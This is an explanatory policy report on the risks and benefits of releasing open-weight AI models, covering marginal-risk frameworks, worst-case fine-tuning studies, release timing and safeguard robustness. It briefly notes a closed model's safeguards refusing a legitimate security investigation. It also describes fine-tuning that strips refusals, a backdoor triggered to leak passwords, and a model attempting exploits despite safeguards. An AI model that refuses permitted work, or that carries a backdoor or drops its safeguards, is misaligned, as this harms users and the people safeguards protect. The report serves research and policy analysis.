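Opponents of restriction can point to American controls on encryption in the 1990s. The government classed strong encryption software as a munition and required a licence to export it. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him and dropped the case in 1996. His supporters printed the program's code in books, which they could legally export, and volunteers overseas scanned it back into computers. The government relaxed most of the controls in 2000.

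The export controls on encryption did affect ordinary people. American companies sold foreign customers deliberately weakened products for years, and in 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak encryption, which left them open to attack. People who were determined to have strong encryption could get PGP. A ban on business use of open models would probably also restrict ordinary users but not determined ones. It would also raise a legal question that American courts had to consider in the encryption dispute, which is whether computer code is speech.

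Before publication, a frontier model is closer to nuclear material than to encryption software. Developing one takes a vast budget and thousands of specialised chips, so, as in the nuclear case, a few producers control a physical input that inspectors can count. A skilled programmer could write an encryption program from published mathematics and run it on a home computer. Hendrycks and colleagues also point out that enemies have cooperated on materials such as uranium out of self-interest. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped to secure Russia's uranium and chemical weapons.

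The nuclear comparison fails in two ways. First, anyone can copy stolen or published weights, which isn't true of a stolen bomb. Second, the computation needed for a fixed AI capability appears to shrink by a factor of 3 to 16 every year, unlike the uranium needed for a bomb. So a chip control that works today has to cover smaller and smaller purchases to keep stopping the same capability.

Proposals for an international halt face the same difficulty. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and others want governments to agree to stop the development of more powerful AI, with limits on the size of training runs and inspections of data centres. A halt would prevent the development of new open-weight models and also stop the closed developers whose methods and model outputs others copy. No other proposal here does both. But everyone would forgo the benefits of better models,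 and the United States and China would have to trust the inspections. Models already published would remain in use.

The limit would also have to keep falling. If training becomes ten times as efficient each year, a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need only 10²⁵ next year, and a fixed limit between the two will no longer block it. The alternative is to restrict research into better training methods as well. Such research would be much harder to inspect than a data centre, because a few people can do some of it with modest computers.

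## Assessing what one more release adds

The marginal risk of an open-weight model is the risk its release adds beyond what existing models, tools and information already make possible. Developers and governments use this measure to judge whether a model's weights are safe to publish. A model that sounds frightening may add very little risk. But if each developer compares its model only with the previous release, the total risk can grow substantially without anyone having approved it.

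### Six steps, applied to one threat

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for estimating marginal risk, adapted from computer security. One of its worked examples is using AI to find software flaws automatically.

1. **Identify the threat.** The analyst says who would do what, and with which resources. Here individual hackers, small groups or states search programs for flaws they can exploit.
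2. **Describe the existing risk.** Attackers already had automated tools, such as fuzzers, which feed a program odd inputs until something breaks. They also need only one flaw, while defenders have to worry about all of them.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** Organisations layer their security so that one flaw doesn't expose everything. They can run the same tools first, and some pay outsiders to report flaws.
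4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which criminals had successfully used open models this way. They also doubted that closed models were much safer, because an attacker's request to find a flaw can look just like a defender's.
5. **Ask how easily defences can adapt.** Defenders could add language models to their own tools, and Google had already put one into its malware-checking service.
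6. **State the assumptions.** The analysis assumes that defenders keep better access to the best tools, that they invest in using them, and that better models don't greatly change the balance between attack and defence.

Based on these answers, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low in early 2024. Steps 4 and 6 would need new answers today. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers (Thinking Machines Lab, *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, 2026). Open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking by only months, so defenders can't count on having much better tools than attackers for long. The doubt about closed models has held up better, since Claude's safeguards misclassified Hugging Face's investigation in July as an attack.

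Kapoor and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion when they applied the same six steps to fake sexual images of real people. Open image models let people with no editing skill make such images of a particular person, and many of the models run on a phone or laptop, whereas developers of closed models can block these requests. They found considerable marginal risk and no easy defence, although platforms can still remove the images and the models built to make them.

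The choice of attacker in step 1 can also change the result. A model might add nothing for a government weapons programme but a good deal for a novice working alone. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) criticises developers for often leaving the attacker vague, and recommends specifying the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment, money and time before testing begins.

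Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven published studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They concluded that none of the six could establish by itself that open models had increased the risk, but not that the studies were wrong. The framework also doesn't determine whether a model should be published. It has no method for weighing risks against benefits and can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

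### The American government's advice in 2024

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, based its advice to the president on marginal risk. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) counts a risk as marginal only if it meets three conditions:

1. It is greater with open weights than with closed ones.
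2. It is greater than the risk from other technologies, such as search engines, and from smaller AI models.
3. It comes from future releases, over and above the weights already in circulation.

The third condition matters most when a government is thinking of restricting publication, since it can't recall the older weights.

NTIA found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. It recommended that the government monitor the risks, with indicators for each risk, a threshold for each indicator, and responses to consider once a model crossed a threshold. The government would also monitor the release lag, which NTIA called the "policymaking runway". NTIA acknowledged that, under this approach, evidence of a danger might appear only after somebody had released a model that posed it.

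In January 2025, President Trump rescinded the executive order behind the NTIA report, as Özcan and colleagues note. Models have also improved since the report. NTIA wrote that no model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. A year later, OpenAI was treating its closed ChatGPT Agent as "High" capability in biology, the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

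Government institutes now do some of the monitoring. CAISI and AISI have measured the runway for hacking and found that it gives officials a few months of warning. But there are still no thresholds tied to a response. Zhang finds that governments recognise restricting open releases as one of the strongest safeguards, but have no clear procedure for deciding when to do so.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

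Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous somebody else could make the larger one. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) considered an attacker who had technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but not the means to train such a model from scratch. They fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared it with other models.

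The researchers compared gpt-oss with OpenAI's closed o3 model and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. For biology, they used a version of o3 that didn't refuse requests, to represent the most an attacker could get by evading its safeguards. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, contributed four more tests.

| Test of the fine-tuned gpt-oss | Against o3 | Against other open-weight models |
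|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge of laboratory work | 1 point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished procedures | Worse | Significantly better |
| SecureBio's four tests, on average | About equal | 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
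| Professional hacking challenges | Worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Both 0% without hints | Not compared |

Fine-tuning helped gpt-oss much more in biology than in hacking. Its hacking failures mostly came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching a copy of software on a private machine, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live network would risk detection.

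OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities already available, without substantially advancing the frontier. The least reassuring result in the comparison came from questions about unpublished procedures, on which gpt-oss was significantly better than the other open-weight models even before the extra fine-tuning. Biologists wrote these questions from their own laboratory work, so a model couldn't have memorised the answers from the internet.

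Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the competing open-weight models, so they probably overstated the marginal risk of gpt-oss, the risk it adds beyond those models. They also used fairly small training sets and simple tools, so they may have understated its absolute risk, since a better-equipped attacker might get more out of it.

The scores also had margins of error several points wide, and most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for steps in an attack. The tests can't show whether a novice would succeed in a real laboratory; that requires trials with people. METR (2025), a research non-profit that reviewed the study's methods for OpenAI, did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights.

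An open-weight model can also add risk even if it only matches a closed model's score, because nobody can cut off its users. An o3 user who asked for help with a weapon had to get past safeguards on a service that OpenAI could monitor, and could lose the account. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic banned accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development.

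### Assessments in 2026

Thinking Machines Lab published a comparable assessment of its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small on 31 July 2026. The company ran its own safety tests and a fine-tuning study that looked for worst-case capabilities. It also gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling, and their tests covered general misuse, vulnerable users, weapons and hacking, and behaviour such as sabotage. In the company's own tests, both models did about as well as other open-weight models. The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond what other open-weight models already posed.

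Even where scores were equal, the company also asked whether Inkling would make a harmful capability easier to use, because the model handles images and sound or because people can customise it easily. Assessments should also consider size. If a new model only matches an old one on a hacking test but runs on one gaming graphics card instead of 18 data-centre chips, many more people can use that capability.

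Assessments this thorough are rare. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four evaluation practices the paper proposes, and most met none. So for most releases, developers give outsiders little evidence about what the model added.

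### How small additions accumulate

Suppose that a risk has an index of 100, and that each new release raises it by 5% of its current level. After ten releases the index is

100 × 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 163.

If ten developers in turn each release a model that raises the risk by 5% over its previous level, the risk grows by about 63% in total, although each developer could truthfully say that its own model added only 5%. After fifteen such releases, the risk would be more than double its original level. If the tests can't detect a change smaller than 10%, all fifteen developers would report no measurable increase.

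Wallace and colleagues give the same warning about their own method. They write that a series of open-weight releases could raise capabilities to a high or critical level without any single clear jump, so developers should also consider absolute risk.

Something like this may already have happened in hacking. In OpenAI's tests in the summer of 2025, neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete a simulated network attack without hints. A year later, the open-weight Kimi K3 completed AISI's 32-step attack in one of ten attempts. The tests used different networks, so their results don't give an exact measure of the change, but it is clearly large. A developer that now published a model equal to Kimi K3 could say that its model added almost nothing to the open-weight models already available.

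That developer would have a point, because attackers can already download Kimi K3 and withholding an equal model would deprive them of very little. But while comparing a model with the latest release is a sensible way to judge a single decision, it works poorly for a policy that covers every release. There are three main ways to deal with this problem.

A government could compare every release with what was available on one fixed date, such as 1 January 2025. In the example, the tenth developer would then have to report an increase of 63%. Such comparisons are practical because testers can rerun old open-weight models on new tests, whereas closed developers regularly retire theirs. But once the total increase is too high, even a model that adds nothing to it will fail. A fixed baseline is therefore more useful for deciding how much to spend on defences than for approving individual models.

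A cumulative limit would cap the total increase. With a limit of 20%, the first three releases would bring the total to 15.8%, and the fourth would raise it to 21.6%, over the limit. The fourth developer would have to withhold its model even though it was no worse than the first three. An institution would also have to divide the allowance among competing companies, several of them in China, and express very different dangers in one unit, which none can do at present.

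Absolute thresholds are easier to apply. A developer decides in advance which capabilities it will not release without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors have published. OpenAI partly relied on this kind of argument for gpt-oss, which was generally no better than o3, a model below the High level in both biology and hacking. But it is hard to prove that a model is below the threshold. Zhang notes that Anthropic admitted in February 2026 that, even after extensive testing, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately funded state weapons programme.

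A capability threshold for withholding models also achieves less once someone has released a model above it. If a Chinese company publishes a model that can help novices make a pathogen, an American company that withholds an equally capable one protects few people. The American company may still have reason to wait if, for instance, its version is smaller or easier to use. NTIA warned that the existence of equally unsafe models does not by itself make it wise to release an unsafe open model.

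The most workable arrangement would use each measure for a different purpose. An absolute threshold would apply to the first model that might cross it, because that release changes what attackers can do. Developers of later models would compare them with what was already public, including how cheap and easy each was to run. Governments would track the total risk added since a fixed date, so they could see when defences were falling behind.

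### Benefits on the same footing

A fair comparison includes only the benefits that one more release adds, as it does for risks. If an existing open-weight model already summarises a hospital's notes well, a slightly better one adds little for that hospital. Small benefits also accumulate, so ten releases that each made open models 5% more useful would together make them 63% more useful.

Measured evidence on the benefits is limited. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effects of advanced open-weight models, so they turned to related fields. One econometric estimate is that open-source software will contribute about 2.2% of national output in the long run. Another estimate, made for the European Commission, is that open science adds €65–95 billion a year to the EU economy. These figures suggest that sharing technical work can be very valuable, but they cover decades of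 software and research, so they can't be used to value a single model.

In AISI's hacking tests, a full run with GLM-5.2 cost slightly more than half as much as one with the closed Opus 4.6. Both defenders and attackers can benefit from that saving. But a company that hosts a model itself also has to pay for security that a closed provider would normally supply. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers hid a backdoor in a copy of one of Alibaba's Qwen models. When the input contained a trigger, the altered model disclosed a project's passwords and keys.

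**Privacy.** Nobody seems to have measured how much a bank or hospital gains by keeping its records on its own machines. The model it runs there doesn't need to be huge. Meta's open-weight Muse Glimmer has 30 billion parameters, and Hugging Face's promotional post *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) recommends it for private document analysis and personal assistants.

**Research.** Scientists need the weights to study how a model works internally, and a permanent copy lets others repeat an experiment. Kapoor and colleagues note that weights alone are not enough for some work, such as tracing a bias back to the training data. The model in the backdoor experiment had only 7 billion parameters, so small models can support useful security research.

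**Competition.** Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training Llama 2 would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices. Start-ups that built on it avoided that expense. The high share of Chinese models on OpenRouter shows that many developers will switch when a cheaper model is good enough. But open weights do little to reduce concentration in the chip industry, which supplies both open and closed developers.

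**Independence.** Foreign customers who lost access to Claude Fable 5 in June would have kept a model they had downloaded. They would still depend on a foreign developer for the next version, and China's draft export rules could make that supply less certain.

No study separates the benefits that need the strongest open-weight models from those that don't. A rough division looks like this:

| Benefit | Older or smaller open models are enough for | Models near the frontier are needed for |
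|---|---|---|
| Lower cost | Routine writing, coding and document work | Hard tasks that now go to expensive closed models |
| Privacy | Most work with confidential records | The hardest analysis of those records |
| Research | Much work on how models function and fail | Abilities and faults found only in the strongest models |
| Competition | Keeping routine services cheap | Challenging the leading closed products |
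| Independence | Keeping a service running if a supplier withdraws | Keeping up with users of the best closed models |
| Cyber defence | Finding familiar kinds of flaw | Finding what attackers' best models can find |

Cyber defence is probably the strongest argument for publishing very capable models, but the best-known example didn't require a frontier model. The version of GLM-5.2 that Hugging Face used for its July investigation was already months behind the leading closed models. Delaying publication of the very best weights by a few months would not have affected that investigation. A permanent halt would do much more harm, because defenders who rely on open models would fall further behind attackers who had found a way to use better ones.

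## Choosing between withholding, a head start for defenders and open release

A developer with a powerful new model can keep it closed, let selected defenders use it for a while before publishing it, or publish the weights at once. Withholding, which people usually defend as a way to gain time, delays some people much longer than others. A foreign intelligence service that can't download one model may steal it, distil it or use a rival's. A volunteer who maintains a small software library has none of those options, so withholding may delay her longest even though it is meant to protect her.

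*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this problem mathematically. It is a single-author preprint with illustrative inputs, so it can't settle what to do with any particular model, but it shows which quantity each argument about delay depends on.

### Four policies and three groups

Commey compares four policies:

1. **Controlled access.** The developer hosts the model or admits approved users, and doesn't publish the weights.
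2. **A defenders-first period.** Selected defenders get the model immediately, and the developer publishes the weights after a set time.
3. **Safeguarded open weights.** The developer publishes at once, with refusals and other safeguards in place.
4. **Minimally restricted open weights.** The developer publishes at once with few safeguards.

Three groups respond to these policies. Sophisticated attackers, such as states and organised criminals, look for a substitute if they can't get the model. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easy to obtain. Dispersed defenders are the many organisations and volunteer programmers who protect their own systems. Commey assumes sophisticated attackers remove the safeguards from open weights immediately. The safeguards still deter some opportunists, but they also slightly hinder defenders.

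Under withholding, the time each group takes to find a substitute follows an exponential distribution, so a group that is still looking has the same chance of finding one in the next week however long it has already looked. If attackers find substitutes at a rate of s per year, their average wait is 1/s years, and the chance that they still have none after t years is e^(−st). Defenders have their own rate, d. If a group has several independent routes to a substitute, such as theft and distillation, its overall rate is the sum of the rates for each route.

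### Why faster attackers don't settle the question

To compare the two groups' access under withholding, Commey adds up the time each spends with the capability and gives later years less weight. If the discount rate is r, a group that finds a substitute at time T and keeps it has discounted access of e^(−rT)/r. Averaging over all the possible values of T gives

attackers' access = (1/r) × s/(s + r)

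defenders' access = (1/r) × d/(d + r).

Because x/(x + r) rises with x, withholding gives attackers more access than defenders exactly when attackers find substitutes faster (s > d). In Commey's illustrative baseline, attackers wait 12.6 months on average and defenders 17. At a discount rate r of 0.35, attackers get 2.09 discounted years of access and defenders 1.90. Immediate publication would give both groups 2.86.

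Publication also gives more capability to everyone who might do harm, so it isn't necessarily the better policy. In the same baseline, 61% of sophisticated attackers and 50% of defenders would have a substitute after one year of withholding. Publication raises both figures to 100%, a gain of 39 percentage points for the attackers and 50 for the defenders. But opportunists, who would have found almost no substitutes by themselves, gain nearly 100 points. If there are many of them and each can do serious damage, the harm they do may outweigh the benefit to defenders.

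The model may also be more useful for attack than for defence. Suppose attackers need six months on average to find a substitute and defenders need two years, but attackers get five times as much out of the model. After a year, publication has still added slightly more to the attackers' expected capability than to the defenders' (0.68 units against 0.61). Published weights can also cause irreversible losses, which Commey counts separately.

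The case for withholding a model weakens as attackers find substitutes faster. If they find them fast enough, publication may become the better policy, but if opportunistic misuse is bad enough, withholding remains better however fast they find them. Withholding is hardest to justify when sophisticated attackers already have an adequate substitute, because it then deprives defenders of a tool without depriving those attackers of anything. The only remaining reasons to withhold are to prevent harm from opportunists and any irreversible losses.

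Commey assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently. In practice, both may be waiting for a rival company's open-weight release, which reaches everyone on the same day. If most substitutes come this way, s and d are nearly equal, and any advantage for attackers must come from theft, fraudulent accounts or greater skill in using the model.

### The odds of a useful head start

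A defenders-first period helps only if defenders use it to put protection in place. Suppose selected defenders deploy protection at a rate of m per year, attackers find substitutes at rate s, and the developer publishes the weights after t years. The chance that defenders finish in a short interval du around time u is m e^(−mu) du. The chance that attackers still have no substitute at that time is e^(−su). Multiplying the two and adding up over the whole period gives

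P = ∫₀ᵗ m e^(−mu) e^(−su) du = m/(m + s) × (1 − e^(−(m+s)t)).

The first factor, m/(m + s), is the chance that defenders would beat attackers if there were no deadline. The second is the chance that one of them finishes before the public release.

Take defenders who need six months on average, so m = 2. For attackers, use 5.5 months, the midpoint of AISI's estimated lag in hacking skills, so s = 12/5.5 = 2.18. With a one-year period,

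P = 2/4.18 × (1 − e^(−4.18)) = 0.478 × 0.985 ≈ 0.47.

Even with a full year, the defenders' chances are slightly below 50%. The table holds the attackers' average at 5.5 months and varies the other two numbers.

| Average time to deploy protection | 3-month period | 6-month period | 1-year period | No public release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 6 months | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
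| 1 year | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 2 years | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

For defenders who need six months to deploy fixes, extending the head start from six months to a year raises the chance of success by only 5 points. Halving their deployment time while keeping the six-month head start raises it by 20 points. A developer or government that wants a head start to succeed should therefore spend more effort on helping defenders install fixes faster than on arguing for a longer head start.

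The figures depend on the exponential assumption. If a substitute always arrived at exactly 5.5 months, the defenders in the worked example would succeed 60% of the time. If their deployment also took exactly six months, they would always be two weeks late. The release lag only roughly approximates attackers' waiting time, because a thief could be faster and a group without enough chips would be slower. The formula also counts protection that arrives a week late as worthless, although it would still stop every later attack.

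### Which policy wins in simulation

For the full comparison, Commey calculates each policy's benefits minus its harm, including irreversible losses, under 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. These inputs include the two groups' speeds, the amount of opportunistic misuse and the benefits of openness. The table shows how often each policy came out best, first with the main ranges for the inputs and then with wider ones.

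| Policy | Main ranges | Wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defenders-first period | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 6.8% | 10.6% |

These percentages count combinations of assumptions, so they are not probabilities, and someone who chose different ranges would get different shares. Controlled access ranks first in only 7.7% of combinations with narrower ranges than the main ones, but in about a third with the wider ranges. Of the 642 combinations in which a defenders-first period ranked first, 118 were close to a tie.

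The simulation is more informative about which inputs matter. Controlled access wins in 2.5% of cases when opportunistic misuse is in the lowest quarter of its range and in 38.2% when it is in the highest. The speed of sophisticated attackers matters less, since the share of cases in which controlled access wins falls from 25.3% to 12.9% as they get faster. It is therefore more important for a reviewer to know how many amateurs a release would enable than how soon a hostile state will catch up, but nobody has measured either.

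In the baseline case, the best policy is a defenders-first period of 1.72 years, which does slightly better than safeguarded open weights. Commey warns against treating this length as a recommendation because it is close to the two-year maximum that the calculation allows. The baseline assumes that defenders need under five months on average for deployment, while attackers need more than a year to find a substitute. With these assumptions, the formula gives the head start a 72% chance of success, which looks optimistic for hacking in 2026.

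### Staged release since GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but at first published only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce misleading text. It then published larger versions in steps. The full model's weights came out 264 days after the announcement, according to Commey. By then, two computer scientists from Brown University had published a replica.

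OpenAI staged the release mainly to gather information. Defenders had no flaw to patch, so OpenAI used the time to look for misuse of the smaller versions before it published the next one. Staging makes sense when nobody knows how dangerous a model is and each version is only slightly more capable than the last. It works less well when a single release may give attackers a skill they can use the same day.

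Developers have recently released weights much faster. The weights of Llama 3.1, DeepSeek R1 and gpt-oss were published the day the models were announced. Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a public hosted service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. Even if Moonshot had reserved those eleven days for defenders, those who need six months on average would have had a 6% chance of being ready in time, according to the formula.

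### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview is the best recent test of a head start for defenders. In April 2026 the company gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain essential software, through Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company held back a general release because no developer yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations would join.

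After one month, partners with their own code and staff had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Anthropic reported these figures itself and does not say how many of the partners' flaws were fixed in total.

Progress was much slower in open-source software, which often relies on volunteers. Anthropic used the model to scan more than 1,000 projects. By 22 May it had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Patching such a flaw took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

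The backlog then grew. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, tracks Anthropic's public record of the scan. On 2 November the record listed 37,966 findings and 217 fixes, only 15 more fixes than on 8 September. VulnCheck calls this "a staggering failure".

The record probably makes the result look worse than it is. Maintainers couldn't fix most of the flaws because Anthropic hadn't yet reported them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports 4,866 findings that maintainers had received and that were still open. On those numbers, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the findings they had received, compared with 0.6% of all findings. VulnCheck itself has traced 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic, twice the number of fixes in the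 company's record. The record also appears to leave out what partners fixed in their own products.

Still, 4% is low, partly because of the quality of the reports. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports because they didn't describe vulnerabilities, and rated six more as low severity. In October, Anthropic said it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws and that people couldn't check them fast enough. It then launched a service that lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves, which moves much of the checking to volunteers who were already overloaded.

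Other developers caught up at different speeds, depending on the skill:

- **Finding flaws.** Substitutes may have existed almost from the start. The R Street Institute treats the disputed claims by Vidoc and Aisle as proof that Anthropic had restricted one model and not the capability. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, also denies that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.
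- **Carrying out long attacks.** In AISI's tests, OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 made a jump comparable to Mythos Preview's in the same month. Kimi K3's weights followed 111 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and Kimi K3 could finish AISI's 32-step attack occasionally.
- **Building exploits.** Kimi K3 scored less than half as much on ExploitBench as the leading American models, which reached 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. GLM-5.3 came closer, and its weights were due less than five months after the Mythos announcement.

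Anthropic itself also shortened the partners' exclusive access. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) recounts that on 9 June, two months after the announcement, the company released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos that passed risky requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Glasswing therefore led to controlled public access rather than the open weights in Commey's second policy.

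The results fit the table fairly well. A company such as Mozilla, which could fix its own code within weeks, gained a lot from the head start, while volunteers who needed many months gained little before open-weight models arrived. Commey recommends tying the end of a defenders-first period to milestones such as tested patches and the share of important software covered, which would show whether the extra time was making software safer. But Anthropic controlled only its own release date. If it had waited until maintainers cleared the backlog, Mythos would still have been restricted long after Kimi K3 was public.

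VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 vulnerabilities, and concludes that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But the number could also be low because maintainers fixed the flaws before attackers found them. The increase in duplicate findings in Anthropic's record, from two in September to more than 1,600 in November, is more worrying. A change in bookkeeping may explain some of the increase, but VulnCheck had warned that other people, who could include attackers, would find the same flaws if they stayed unfixed for long.

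Open release in April would probably have been worse. Attackers would immediately have had a strong tool for building exploits, and maintainers who couldn't handle one company's reports would have received reports from everyone. Permanent restriction also has drawbacks. The Stimson Center accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of this kind, but argues that continued restriction concentrates power in a few companies and agencies and draws money away from better defences. Commey adds that a developer earns money from controlled access whether or not it makes anyone safer, and that open release can also be profitable while other people are harmed by misuse. So neither kind of company is a neutral judge of how long a restriction should last.

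### Tiered release

Özcan and colleagues propose basing access to a model on how dangerous it is. Government safety institutes would set thresholds and test models against them, and developers would keep publishing most models openly. If a model crossed a threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials could download it, much as UK Biobank shares medical data with approved scientists. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox, without access to its weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier.

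Such tiers would help decide which models need special treatment. Commey leaves that question aside by starting with a model already known to be dangerous. But a capability threshold alone isn't enough to determine how long a restriction remains useful. Commey points out that two equally capable models can need different policies if attackers have a substitute for one and not the other. A model like Mythos Preview would have belonged in a restricted tier in April 2026, but less clearly once comparable weights were public.

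A tier should therefore come with conditions that trigger a review. Commey suggests reopening a decision when a foreign developer publishes new weights, when running a model becomes much cheaper, when someone removes its safeguards, or when defenders fail to install the fixes they promised. Foreign developers published new weights every few weeks in 2026, so a yearly review would be too slow.

Restricted downloads could also have helped Hugging Face in July, when closed services refused to analyse the attack on its systems. Commey recommends that operators of critical infrastructure keep a vetted model on their own machines for such emergencies, or arrange in advance for a closed provider to relax its safeguards for identified staff. The vetted model could be a restricted download rather than a public release.

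The comparison with medical data is imperfect, though, because a leak from UK Biobank would harm the people in the database, whereas a leak of weights would give everyone the model permanently. The risk of a leak also grows with each recipient. If every organisation had a 1% chance of leaking its copy in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 39% with 50 recipients and 87% with 200. Restricted downloads therefore suit a few organisations that can protect the file, while a sandbox or a hosted service would suit the rest better.

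## Building safeguards into the weights

Users can fine-tune away an open-weight model's refusals because the dangerous knowledge is still in the model. After pre-training, developers teach the model to refuse by training it on examples of declining dangerous requests, with far fewer examples than pre-training uses. This affects when the model uses its knowledge, and reversing it takes much less training than teaching the knowledge from scratch. Developers could instead release a model that never learned the dangerous knowledge. Experiments suggest that this protects better than refusals do, at least for specialised biology, though a capable attacker can still undo the protection. There is much less evidence on whether this works for hacking.

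### How refusals and unlearning hold up

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. They tried 40 settings for each pair of model and attack, and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. Without that limit, some of the results would be models that agree to everything but are too damaged to be much help. Every model had at least one serious weakness, including five whose makers had trained them further to make their refusals last.

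Some open-weight models' safeguards fail even without tampering. NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to build exploits in the joint British and American tests.

Researchers have tried two main ways to make safeguards last. In tamper-resistant training, the developer simulates attempts to remove the safeguards and adjusts the model until the safeguards survive. Unlearning aims to erase a topic after the model has learned it, for example by scrambling the internal signals that the topic triggers. Both have a poor record. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that inventors of such defences often claim they withstand thousands or even tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. When other researchers attack the same defences, the best withstand several hundred steps.

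Unlearning can also fail by accident. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that one leading method quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. A hospital that adapted such a model to its own records might therefore restore the dangerous knowledge without realizing it.

### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues, who work at the non-profit EleutherAI, AISI and Oxford, wanted to know whether a model would stay ignorant of a subject if it had never read about it. They built a filter with two stages:

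1. A program searched every document for terms that a language model had collected from 24,453 documents on subjects related to biological threats. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further checks.
2. A small classifier, which had learned from examples labelled partly by experts, read the remaining documents and rejected those it judged too close to the subject.

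The filter used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search had flagged, over 8% of the total. They then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens.

The researchers measured the effect of filtering with multiple-choice questions about harmless knowledge related to bioweapons work. The standard test is easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scores 46%, while guessing would score 25%. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a harder format in which the model never sees the choices side by side. The filtered models scored about as well as chance in that format, and did not get noticeably worse at general knowledge, common sense or reading.

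The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject, using up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by the best earlier methods. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia had no effect on them.

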